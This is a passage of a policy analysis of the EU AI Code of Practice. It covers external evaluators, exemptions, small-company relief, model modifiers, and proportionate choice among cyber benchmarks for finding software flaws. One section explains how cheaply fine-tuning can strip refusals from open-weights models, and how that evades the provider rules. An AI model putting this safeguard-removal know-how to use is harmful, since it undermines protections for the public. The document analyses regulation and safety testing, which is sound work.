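The provider may not store or analyse what evaluators type into the model, or the model's answers, without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, it could use their questions to train its next model to pass their tests, or prepare a rebuttal before they had finished.

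The company must attach any available reports from the evaluators to its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows. Attaching a report does not imply that the company agrees with it, and the evaluators keep control over publication. The company must also explain why it chose the evaluators and whether and how their findings influenced its decision to release the model.

A provider that uses outside evaluators must describe the access and resources it gave them, or arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly. The AI Office should prefer to hear from the evaluators, because a provider has little reason to volunteer that it gave them too little time or slow access to the model.

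A signatory has to attach the evaluators' report only if it is "available". If the evaluators have not finished writing it by the release date, the AI Office has only the signatory's account of what they found. A signatory can also release a model against the evaluators' advice if it can justify its own view that the risks are acceptable.

### Free access after release

Under Measure 3.5, outside testing continues once the model is on the market. For each risk, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators adequate free access to the most capable version on sale, to its chain of thought, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. "Free" most naturally means without charge. A signatory can provide access through its usual programming interface, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the parameters. It must publish its criteria for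 selecting applicants, and may apply stricter criteria for access to the version with the fewest safeguards than to the public one.

Samwald and colleagues wrote several protections for evaluators into this measure. The company may use the results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and it may not train its models on the test material without permission. It also may not retaliate by legal or technical means, for instance by suing evaluators or closing their accounts, as long as they:

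- do not intentionally disrupt the service without permission;
- do not intentionally misuse confidential user data, and delete any they come across as soon as the law allows;
- do not intentionally use their access for anything that seriously endangers the public;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure can let the company delay publication for at most 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of a finding. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

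The ban on retaliation covers only legal and technical measures. A provider that dislikes a report can still hire a different evaluator next time, which may worry a small evaluator more than a lawsuit. Appendix 3.5 contains no equivalent ban or time limit for evaluations before release, so evaluators at that stage depend more on the contracts they negotiate.

### When a company finds no evaluator

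Appendix 3.5 of the Code exempts a signatory from using independent evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is a similarly safe model. The second is when the signatory fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite "early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days, and despite promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified.

"Early" has to mean early enough for the evaluators to do the work. Suppose the company behind Linden, the hypothetical model from the earlier sections, plans to release it on 15 September 2027. An evaluation of 20 business days must start by 18 August. If contracts and security checks take three weeks, the company must choose an evaluator by 28 July, and a call open for 20 business days must be published by 30 June. A company that published its call in August could not credibly blame a shortage of evaluators for its failure to appoint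 one.

The wording also covers more than a shortage of evaluators. A company can "fail to appoint" one because it offered too little money or insisted on approving the final report. Given the Code's purpose, the AI Office should not accept a failure that the company caused by offering unreasonable terms. The company has to justify its use of the exemption in the Model Report, and the AI Office could ask for the terms it offered as well as proof that it issued a call for evaluators.

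A company that uses this exemption must account for the "potential additional uncertainty" when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how, but the general rules on the safety margin offer a method, because they mention both under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. Suppose the company's next tier for cyber risk begins at a score of 60% on a set of hacking challenges. Its own testers get 51% from Linden, and it normally adds five points for measurement error and later improvements, which gives 56%. But outside evaluators scored its last four models 2, 4, 6 and 10 points higher than its own testers did. Adding the average gap of 5.5 points brings Linden to 61.5%, so the company should treat the model as having reached the tier and apply the safeguards it planned for that level. If an outside evaluator had tested Linden and got 53%,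 the same five-point margin would have given 58%, which is below the tier.

By this measure, the exemption is reasonably proportionate. The burden of a missing evaluation is small for a company whose model is far below a tier, and becomes large as the model gets close to one. But a company could write that it had considered the uncertainty and found it small. A company with no history of outside tests would also have no gap to measure.

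The two exemptions reflect different aspects of proportionality. The exemption for similarly safe models depends on risk, whereas the exemption for a failed search depends on feasibility and applies however dangerous the model is. A model with unprecedented abilities might well qualify for the second, because few outsiders would know how to test those abilities. Measure 3.5 partly makes up for this by requiring free access for evaluators after release. It exempts similarly safe models but not failed searches, so a company that found no evaluator before release must still provide access afterwards.

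### The dispute over Recital 114

Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators. Recital 114, which explains the evaluation duty, refers to adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". During the drafting of the Code, Microsoft's German subsidiary relied on this phrase to argue that outside testing should be voluntary. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, lists two submissions on the subject that the subsidiary sent to the German economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025.

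In its February submission, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, sufficient time, computing budgets and engineering support on request. It said this went far beyond the norm, which was for companies to give selected assessors access under strict conditions. In April, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it argued that the Act requires providers to evaluate their models but prescribes no method, and that the recital allows them to choose. It added that evaluation science was immature, that few outsiders had the right expertise, and that there were no established criteria yet for judging whether an external test was valid. It concluded that a mandate would use up limited resources for an uncertain benefit.

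Microsoft has a point about the law, since "internal or independent external" is difficult to read as requiring both in every case. But "as appropriate" can mean that the right choice depends on the risk, in which case a provider could not choose whichever it preferred. The recital's phrase also concerns adversarial testing, which belongs to Article 55(1)(a). The European Commission connects outside evaluators with Article 55(1)(b), the broader duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. That argument does not rely on the recital, but the Commission overstates its case when it describes outside evaluators' involvement as "set out in" point (b), which does not mention them.

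The Code can exceed the Act's minimum requirements because signing is voluntary. MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Microsoft signed. The dispute now matters most for companies that have not signed, which could argue from Recital 114 that internal testing is an adequate alternative to outside evaluation.

### Why self-testing may be too weak

The main reply to Microsoft is about incentives. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists conflicts of interest among the key problems when AI companies assess their own models. Anka Reuel, one of its co-authors, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, is reported as making a similar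 argument. She said that when companies write their own tests and grade themselves, the results can be biased and may not generalise beyond specific settings.

Honest in-house evaluators can still be biased, because evaluating a model involves many small decisions, such as how many prompts to try, whether to investigate an odd refusal and when to stop. A team whose employer has announced a launch date has a reason to stop early. The usual error in testing for dangerous abilities is to find too little, and stopping early makes that error more likely.

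Strong internal checks could in principle achieve the same result as outside testing at lower cost, which would make outside testing unnecessary in the legal sense. But few companies appear to have such checks. When Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve companies' written safety frameworks, seven scored 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also 0%. These scores make it harder to argue that internal testing is as reliable as outside testing.

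Dependence on developers' own results also affects people who never deal with the companies directly. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, then relied heavily on evidence from developers for its own claims about AI capabilities. Outside tests would give such bodies another source of evidence.

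Reuel supports Microsoft's complaint about the science, telling the American broadcaster NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results get less accurate as evaluations expand from single models to systems of many agents. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, on why it is difficult to learn much from a test about behaviour in other settings. But immature science weakens internal tests just as much. If anything, it strengthens the case for a second opinion, because two teams that choose different methods are less likely to miss the same thing.

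Outside evaluators have conflicts of interest too. The company usually decides which evaluators to hire and how much access to give them, and NPR describes the balance of power as lopsided. Evaluators also stand to gain work from rules that require outside evaluation. On balance, outside testing is a useful check on a company's own results when an error could change the decision to release a model, and much less useful when the model is far below a dangerous level.

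### From the drafts to the final text

The third draft called for outside assessment both before and after release and emphasised white-box or grey-box access, meaning full or partial access to a model's internal workings. Some readers were dissatisfied for the opposite reason to Microsoft's. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, found the role of external evaluations unclear and warned that big American technology companies were weakening the Code.

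The final text rejects Microsoft's main request but meets some of its practical concerns:

| Microsoft's request in 2025 | Final Code |
|---|---|
| Make outside evaluation optional | Mandatory for signatories, with two exemptions |
| Encourage it only for models with additional risks | Exempts similarly safe models |
| Encourage it only if the provider lacks expertise of its own | No such condition |
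| Encourage it only if the provider can find qualified assessors | Exempts a provider whose early search fails |
| Drop "non-restrictive" access | "Adequate" access, with access to the model's internals "as appropriate" |
| Accept bug bounties and outside research as alternatives after release | Lists both as monitoring methods, but still requires free access for evaluators |
| Remove detailed qualifications for internal evaluation teams | Keeps them as indications of competence |

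The condition about in-house expertise is the most important one missing from the final Code. The companies with the most dangerous models also tend to have the best internal teams, so Microsoft's version would have exempted those companies from outside testing first. It would also have treated outside evaluation as a way to fill gaps in knowledge, when much of its value comes from the evaluator having no stake in the launch.

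### The supply of evaluators

How often companies can use the exemption for failing to find a qualified evaluator depends on how many exist. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have yet to find a stable source of income. More than 70 organisations attended a European Commission workshop on evaluation in December 2024, but many would not meet the requirements of Appendix 3.5. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for the July 2026 workshop, but it accepted a strong record in AI governance as well as experience of testing models, so this figure is not a count of qualified evaluators either.

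As a rough estimate, if ten new models a year needed outside evaluation for all four specified risks, evaluators would have to carry out 40 evaluations of about a month each. Ten qualified organisations could do four each. But most specialise in one or two risks, and several companies may release models in the same month, so there could be too few evaluators for one risk while those for another have spare capacity.

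NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published advice in July for current and prospective third-party evaluators on running existing automated tests. UK AISI, the network's British member, highlights the recommendations on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and eliciting a model's abilities. The advice could help more organisations run such tests well. It is less useful for the open-ended testing that the Code also requires, or for studies with human participants.

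What counts as proportionate may also change as the number of outside evaluators grows. In 2025 the field was small, so it was easy to believe a provider that said it had searched for an evaluator and found none. With more evaluators available, providers should find it harder to justify the exemption, even though its wording stays the same.

### Practice in 2026

Companies became much more supportive of outside evaluation in public in the autumn of 2026. After a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved unexpectedly, Anthropic's chief executive promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive soon endorsed the idea. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document presented by President Trump. According to NPR, it includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.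 Meta, which declined to sign the Code, has thus promised some form of outside assessment in the United States. The AI Evaluator Forum also lists Microsoft's chief executive among the industry leaders calling for embedded evaluators. This does not contradict Microsoft's earlier objection, which was to making outside testing a requirement.

These promises are less specific than Appendix 3.5. The American document covers the assessment of "safety practices", which need not include testing a particular model before its release. CNBC reported that OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors in October. OpenAI had also just dismissed three employees, two of whom believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company disputed this and attributed the dismissals to violations of its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, the case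 shows a limit of the Code, whose Measure 3.5 protects evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who talk to them. The Code's separate whistleblowing provision concerns information that staff give to public authorities.

It is harder to tell which releases have had an outside evaluation that would satisfy the Code. The Panoplia Laboratories trial that informed the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro would not be enough by itself, because it tested older models and Appendix 3.5 requires outsiders to evaluate the new one. The Code requires public summaries to describe results and safeguards only at a high level, so a company does not have to name its evaluators in them. The AI Office can request more information, and its first requests, in August 2026, included questions about independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq.

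The AI Office is considering a more intensive form of outside testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Topics include which extra qualifications these evaluators need, how long they should stay, and when a company may delay or redact their findings.

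Embedded evaluators could examine models that a company uses internally and may never release, which a test shortly before launch would miss. They could also watch the company's own tests, including the decisions about when to stop. But embedding them would be expensive, and evaluators who spend a year among a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them. The AI Office has therefore put cooling-off periods and the rotation of evaluators on its list of possible topics. For most models above the compute threshold, a month of testing by a competent outsider would probably be enough. Embedding would be easier to justify at the few companies whose internal models are well ahead of anything on the market.

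## Small companies and companies that modify another's model

A month of outside testing is a minor expense for Google but a serious one for a company with sixty employees. The Code therefore gives smaller providers some relief. The Commission's guidelines also exempt most companies that modify someone else's model from evaluating it. Both rules depend on who the company is, but a company of any size can produce a dangerous model.

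### The size limits

The relief applies to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and to small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs), which have outgrown the SME category but are still fairly small. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) sets the SMC limits, which a paper from the Council of the EU describes as three times those for SMEs.

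| Category | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| SMC | Fewer than 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

To qualify as an SME, a company must meet the staff limit but only one of the two financial limits. A laboratory with 80 employees, €5 million in sales and €1 billion of investors' money in the bank therefore qualifies.

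If another company holds 25% or more of the laboratory, the laboratory must add the same share of that company's staff and finances to its own. For example, a 30% stake held by a cloud company with 100,000 employees would add 30,000 people. Stakes held by venture capital funds normally don't count, but a company generally cannot be an SMC if public bodies control 25% or more of it. An SMC that grows past the limits keeps its status until it has exceeded them for two accounting periods in a row.

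The limits may soon differ between EU laws. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026) describes a provisional deal in June to raise the SMC limits to 1,000 employees and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets. MLex's *New 'small mid-cap company' category backed by EU lawmakers in committee* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in the autumn. The deal concerns other laws, such as the rules on financial markets. The AI Act refers to the Commission's recommendation, so the higher limits would not automatically apply to it.

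### What the Code relaxes

European Union's *Article 56* requires reporting commitments in codes of practice to reflect "differences in size and capacity" between participants. Recital (h) of the Code is slightly broader. It accepts that simplified ways of complying should be possible for SMEs and SMCs "as proportionate", and not only in reporting. Samwald and colleagues turned this into a few specific concessions:

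| Duty | Other signatories | SMEs and SMCs |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | Full detail | Less detail, as far as their size and capacity make this necessary |
| Overseeing risk management | A board committee or independent body | One board member |
| Supporting and monitoring risk management | An executive who does not also run research or products | An executive, who may also run them |
| Checking that risk management works | An audit chief or similar, with an internal audit function | Periodic review by the board |
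| Arranging outside evaluators before release and giving them access afterwards | Required | Required, but they may ask the AI Office for support or resources |

The three governance rows describe arrangements that the Code presumes sufficient, so a company of any size could argue for a different structure.

None of these concessions lowers the evaluation standard. Measure 3.2 and Appendices 3.1 to 3.4 contain no exception for small companies, so a company with sixty employees must test to the same standard as Google.

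A small company may give less detail in its Model Report, but the Code does not allow it to leave out unfavourable results. Measure 10.1 also requires every signatory to keep a detailed description of its evaluations in case the AI Office asks for one, so a shorter report saves only some of the documentation work.

The governance concessions weaken a company's internal check if the executive who monitors the risks also wants to launch the product. An outside evaluator then becomes more important, but a small company may struggle to afford one. The AI Office "may" help but is not obliged to, and the Code does not specify whether help means money, computing power or just introductions. A small provider that cannot appoint an evaluator can use the same exemption for a failed search as any other provider, but the AI Office should expect it to have asked for help first.

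Companies could also save money by sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, as Recital (e) of the Code suggests. A small company could run tests that a larger one had already designed and debugged. This would reduce the cost without reducing the quality, although the small company would still need people who could interpret the results.

### What the Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, extended several of the Act's advantages for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to small mid-cap companies (SMCs). Almost all of these advantages concern high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. Under the regulation, SMCs can now use simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems and get priority access to the AI Office's regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing new systems. A provider's size also affects how it implements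 its quality management system, but the provider must "in any event" keep the rigour that compliance requires.

The Omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55, which contain the systemic-risk rules, or Article 56(5). It did affect the Code indirectly, because the Code's glossary adopts any definition in Article 3 of the Act, and Article 3 now defines both SMEs and SMCs. The SMC definition refers only to the point of the Commission's annex that contains the ceilings, not to the points on ownership. A court would probably apply the ownership rules anyway, because otherwise a large company could claim the relief by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

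The Omnibus also limits fines for SMCs, but not for failing to evaluate a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Under most of the rules on high-risk systems, the maximum fine for an SMC with a turnover of €100 million is now the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, which is €3 million. If the same company fails to evaluate a general-purpose model with systemic risk, Article 101 still applies and the maximum is the higher of the two, €15 million, although the Commission must keep the actual fine proportionate.

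### How often the relief can matter

Few small companies train models above 10^25 FLOP. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs €2 an hour to rent, reaching the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours, or roughly €14 million. This estimate leaves out staff, data, and failed or experimental runs, which could easily multiply the total.

A company funded by its sales could hardly afford this while staying below the SME limits, but one funded by investors could, because investment doesn't count as turnover. The companies most likely to benefit are therefore young, well-funded laboratories with few staff and little revenue.

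No provider above the threshold appears to have said publicly that it uses the relief. Mistral is the only plausible candidate among the best-known signatories, and it qualifies only if it meets the staff limit and one of the financial limits. The relief will matter more if training gets cheaper and the threshold stays the same.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many more small companies adapt models that others have trained, usually by fine-tuning them on a smaller set of specialised data. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that does this becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

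Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the criterion applies only to companies other than the original provider.

A company that modifies another's model may be unable to find out or estimate how much compute the original provider used. In that case, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. These figures are only a fallback, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents them as the ordinary thresholds.

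Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the modification threshold is 10^25. Four other companies train the model further:

| Further training | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens, to remove refusals | 6 × 10^18 | 0.00002% | Not by the compute test |
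| 5 billion tokens of legal documents | 6 × 10^21 | 0.02% | Not by the compute test |
| 5 trillion tokens of computer code | 6 × 10^24 | 20% | Only if it has to use the fallback |
| 9 trillion tokens of scientific text | 1.08 × 10^25 | 36% | Yes |

The company training on code shows why a modifier should ask for the original model's training compute. The company's own compute is well below 10^25, the threshold that applies if it has this figure. If it doesn't, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10^24 and the company becomes a provider.

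By the earlier estimate, the company training on scientific text would spend about €15 million on compute. The evaluation duty therefore applies to someone modifying a model this large only if they spend as much as a developer at the systemic-risk threshold, and few small companies will do that by accident.

A modifier might also push a model over the systemic-risk threshold. If the original model used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier adds 3 × 10^24, the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original, and the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The Act counts "cumulative" compute, which suggests that the modified model would be presumed to have systemic risk even though the original was not.

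### What such a modifier must evaluate

The European Commission says that, for the ordinary duties, a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model only has to document its own changes and new training data. But a company that becomes the provider of a modified model with systemic risk must comply with all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

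This difference makes sense because a list of new training data can be accurate without describing the rest of the model, but an evaluation of the new data alone would reveal little. Training a model on scientific text might improve its knowledge of viruses and might also weaken its refusals in unrelated areas. A modifier that has signed the Code must therefore carry out a full assessment of the whole modified model before release, covering all four specified risks.

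A company that modifies another's model could save work by obtaining the original provider's risk scenarios, test methods and results. In recital (e), signatories recognise that cooperation with downstream modifiers may involve agreements to share such information, but the recital does not oblige the original provider to share anything. The Omnibus strengthened a duty to share for AI systems. If another company turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally supply information and technical access, including for testing. The Omnibus added no equivalent duty towards companies that modify general-purpose models.

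The modifier is also unlikely to qualify for the exemptions for similarly safe models, since a company that spends €15 million on further training presumably expects a more capable model.

### Cheap modifications that remove safeguards

The company in the table that removes the model's refusals needs about four chip-hours, which cost less than €10 at the same rates. Even if the real cost were a hundred times higher, an individual could afford it. The modified model could be far more dangerous than the version trained on scientific text, yet the company would not count as a provider under the compute test.

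The Commission could still rely on the broader criterion, since removing safeguards from a highly capable model arguably causes a significant change in its systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the assessment as case by case, with a presumption above one third. The European Commission's own FAQ is less flexible. It says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", which it identifies with the one-third test, and a modifier could reasonably rely on that. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a newer FAQ also considers operational control over the resulting system, but one third remains the only numerical test.

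In practice, the duty falls on the original provider. Under Measure 5.1, its safeguards must be robust enough against fine-tuning attacks, given how it plans to distribute the model. Appendix 3.3 requires it to test the safeguards under such attacks. Samwald and colleagues also list "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a source of systemic risk. A company that publishes weights should therefore assume that someone will train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and should judge its risk in that state. If the company filtered dangerous knowledge out of the original data, it should also test whether training with little compute can restore that knowledge.

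Leaving most evaluation to the original provider is proportionate because one well-resourced company tests the model once, and thousands of modifiers do not have to repeat the tests. But this arrangement depends entirely on the original provider. If that company tests badly, or its model is below the systemic-risk threshold, there may be nobody who has to evaluate a dangerous modified version.

It also leads to oddly different requirements for companies releasing the same model. Releasing a version without refusals would probably be a material change for the original provider, so the Code would require a full assessment first. An outsider can release the same version without testing it. The Commission could reduce this gap by stating that deliberately removing safeguards from a model with systemic risk counts as a significant change, however little compute it takes. This would be difficult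 to enforce against anonymous individuals, but it would give companies a clear rule.

### Whether duties should follow risk or size

The argument for equal duties is that a cyberattack does the same harm whether the model used in it came from a small company or a large one. A small company may also have less experience and weaker internal checks, which is a reason for more testing.

The counterargument is that the same duties burden small companies more than large ones. If a full set of evaluations costs €2 million, that is 5% of turnover for a company with €40 million in sales and 0.005% for one with €40 billion. Established companies can spread the cost over many customers and reuse their tests, while a newcomer has to pay before it has sold anything. Strict duties could therefore protect the largest companies from competition.

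Lawmakers have accepted versions of this reply elsewhere. Recital 6 of the Omnibus justifies relief for SMCs on the grounds that they share administrative burdens with SMEs. The European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* warns of "cliff-edge situations", in which a company's obligations rise sharply once it outgrows the SME limits. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by the industry group ACT, reports members' concern that the high-risk obligations were disproportionate for small companies. These arguments are mostly about paperwork and high-risk systems, so they are weak evidence about the cost of testing frontier models.

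The reply is convincing for reports and committees, where a small company can often achieve the same purpose with less. It is much less convincing for evaluations, because a company's turnover has no effect on whether a cheaper test misses a dangerous ability. The Code makes this distinction in about the right place, but it does little about the cost. Public funding for outside evaluators, or free access to well-maintained tests, would help small providers compete without testing their models less thoroughly. The Code already allows the AI Office to offer such support, and a firm commitment to provide it would help a small provider more than a shorter Model Report would.

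## Choosing a proportionate test: the example of software vulnerabilities

The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations from companies of every size, but a company can usually choose among several tests whose costs differ greatly. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026), published in the journal *Science* in February, proposes a method for choosing among them. Nine of its 22 authors work at the AI Office, and the others include researchers from universities, SaferAI and the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the method is not Commission policy, but it gives a good idea of how some of the office's staff approach the question.

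The article grew out of workshops that the AI Office held on proportionality in model evaluations. Mougan and colleagues concluded that nobody had a clear, scientifically grounded way to determine when requiring an evaluation is proportionate. They write for regulators because the proportionality principle binds public authorities, but a provider can use the same reasoning to defend its choice of test in a Model Report.

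### How the three parts of proportionality apply to a test

Mougan and colleagues measure a test's effectiveness by its "informational value", meaning how much evaluators learn from it about the risk in question. A test is suitable if it reaches a minimum level of informational value. They suggest four criteria:

- Realistic: the test resembles real conditions. In a hacking test, these include noisy inputs, incomplete information and human behaviour.
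- Sensitive: the scores change when the model's abilities change. A test that every model passes, or every model fails, is not sensitive.
- Specific: the test measures something that matters to the risk scenario, such as a step in a cyberattack.
- Rigorous: the evaluators follow measurement science, so the results are valid and reliable.

Each criterion is a matter of degree, and the authors would decide case by case, with advice from scientists, how much is enough. Most of this is already in Appendix 3 of the Code, but the emphasis on sensitivity is a useful addition because the Code does not expressly exclude saturated benchmarks.

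A test is necessary if no other test provides at least as much information with less burden. Burden includes the money, computing power and staff time needed to develop and run the test. It also includes intrusiveness, for example if evaluators need access to sensitive parts of the model or the company has to interrupt its service. These different burdens are hard to compare. For example, a company may object more to a cheap test that requires the model's weights than to an expensive test through the ordinary interface.

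Balancing compares the information a test provides with the burden it imposes, and a test fails if the two are clearly out of proportion. Mougan and colleagues take into account how likely and severe the harm from the model is, and how confident the evaluators are in that estimate. Before anyone has tested the model, evaluators can rely on early signs such as its training data or expected number of users. The provider's capacity also matters, but less if the provider caused its own difficulties, for example by leaving two weeks before launch for a test that takes a month.

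Considering a company's capacity goes further than the Code, which has no lower evaluation standard for small companies. This approach is compatible with the Code if capacity affects only the choice between tests that meet the Code's standard. A small company could then use a public benchmark that meets that standard, where a large one might build its own.

### The burden-effectiveness curve

The method is easiest to understand as a chart, with burden on the horizontal axis and effectiveness on the vertical axis. Each kind of test is a curve, because evaluators can run the same test more or less thoroughly, for instance by changing the number of tasks or the quality of the scaffolding. Each point on the curve is one evaluation.

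Each task added to a test tends to improve the estimate less than the one before. If a model's true success rate is 20%, a test with 40 tasks measures it to within about 12 percentage points either way (at 95% confidence). With 300 tasks the margin falls to 4.5 points, and with 1,500 tasks to 2 points.

A horizontal line on the chart marks the minimum effectiveness for a suitable test. The Pareto frontier consists of the evaluations that no other evaluation beats, so evaluators who want to learn more than a frontier evaluation reveals have to accept more burden. Evaluations off the frontier fail the necessity step. In the balancing step, the regulator chooses a point on the frontier.

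Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model can find unknown flaws in software, and experts can score each test's information from 0 to 100. They set the minimum at 30. All the numbers here are invented:

| Test | Information | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz on security terms | 15 | €1,000 | Unsuitable |
| 15 planted flaws in one program | 35 | €5,000 | Remains |
| 100 old hacking puzzles | 50 | €80,000 | Unnecessary |
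| 50 real flaws in 25 programs | 60 | €50,000 | Remains |
| 1,000 real flaws, with expert review | 80 | €400,000 | Remains |

The quiz costs the least, but a model can define the terms correctly without being able to find a flaw. The puzzles are informative enough to be suitable, but the test with 50 real flaws is more informative and costs €30,000 less. The regulator therefore cannot justify requiring the puzzles.

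Three tests remain. Moving from the planted flaws to the 50 real flaws costs €1,800 for each extra point of information, and moving from those 50 to the 1,000 real flaws costs €17,500 per point. The most expensive test is probably excessive for a model that cannot trigger any planted flaw, but it could easily be worth the money for a model that triggers nearly all of them and will soon have millions of users.

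Nobody has fixed how much information the regulator needs, so a €5,000 test and a €400,000 test can both pass the necessity step. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on the balancing step.

### Three tests for one scenario

Mougan and colleagues apply the method to a scenario in which a malicious user uses an AI model to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three public tests, in which a model can make repeated attempts in a controlled environment.

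*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) is the simplest test. It uses a copy of the web server Nginx in which the organisers of a hacking competition planted 14 flaws. The model receives the files with the flaw, the code of the program that will run its answer, and the type of crash it should cause. It must write an input that causes the crash. If it fails, it receives the result, criticises its attempt and tries again, up to 15 times in all. Mavroudis is also a co-author of the *Science* article.

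*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 25 real software systems with 40 flaws, for which organisations had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. A flaw in one system, Lunary, let a user delete someone else's project. Each flaw provides three tasks. In "Detect", the model must find a flaw without knowing what to look for. In "Exploit", it receives a report on the flaw and must attack it. In "Patch", it must repair it. A discovery in "Detect" counts if the model's attack works on the flawed system but fails on at least one repaired version. Evaluators can give hints to make the search easier. Adding a system or a task takes up to tens of hours of manual work.

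*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 1,507 old flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in 188 open-source projects. In the main task, the model gets a short description of the flaw and the source code from before the repair, typically hundreds of thousands of lines. It must write an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

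| | HonestCyberEval | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 14, planted | 40, real | 1,507, real |
| Software | One web server | 25 systems | 188 projects |
| Main task | Trigger a flaw in the files supplied | Find, exploit and repair flaws | Reproduce a described flaw |
| Model fees for a full run | About $1 to $327 | About $80 to $860 | About $3,000 |
| Best score in the original paper | 13 of 14 | Detect 12.5%, Exploit 67.5%, Patch 90% | 22% |

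The total fees for BountyBench cover all three kinds of task, with up to three attempts at each. The CyberGym figure is for models with extended reasoning switched off. Wang and colleagues also offer a random subset of 300 flaws for evaluators with smaller budgets, and GPT-5 scored its 22% on that subset.

### Why all three pass the necessity step

Mougan and colleagues argue that each test supplies part of the Pareto frontier, meaning that it can reach a level of effectiveness that neither of the others can reach with less burden. HonestCyberEval is cheap and easy to set up, but unrealistic, because nobody points real attackers to the right file. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work, and its range of tasks helps evaluators tell models apart, but evaluators have to set up and connect several systems. CyberGym covers the most flaws, so its results are statistically the most reliable,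 but it appears to be the most expensive.

The paper calls the case simplified and gives no measurements, and its ranking is open to dispute. It credits CyberGym with highly realistic tests of "end-to-end discovery and exploitation", but CyberGym's main task gives the model a description of a flaw that someone has already found. Wang and colleagues also provide a harder level without the description, at which GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws. They leave exploitation, such as turning a crash into control of a computer, to future work. CyberGym also covers only memory errors, mostly in programs written in C and C++, while BountyBench includes other faults, such as missing permission checks. BountyBench's Detect task is small, but it is arguably the more relevant test of whether a model could help an attacker find unknown flaws.

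The differences in burden are also less clear than they seem. At the same rate, the 300-flaw version of CyberGym would cost about $600, less than some runs of BountyBench. BountyBench would then stay on the frontier only if its variety were worth more than CyberGym's larger sample.

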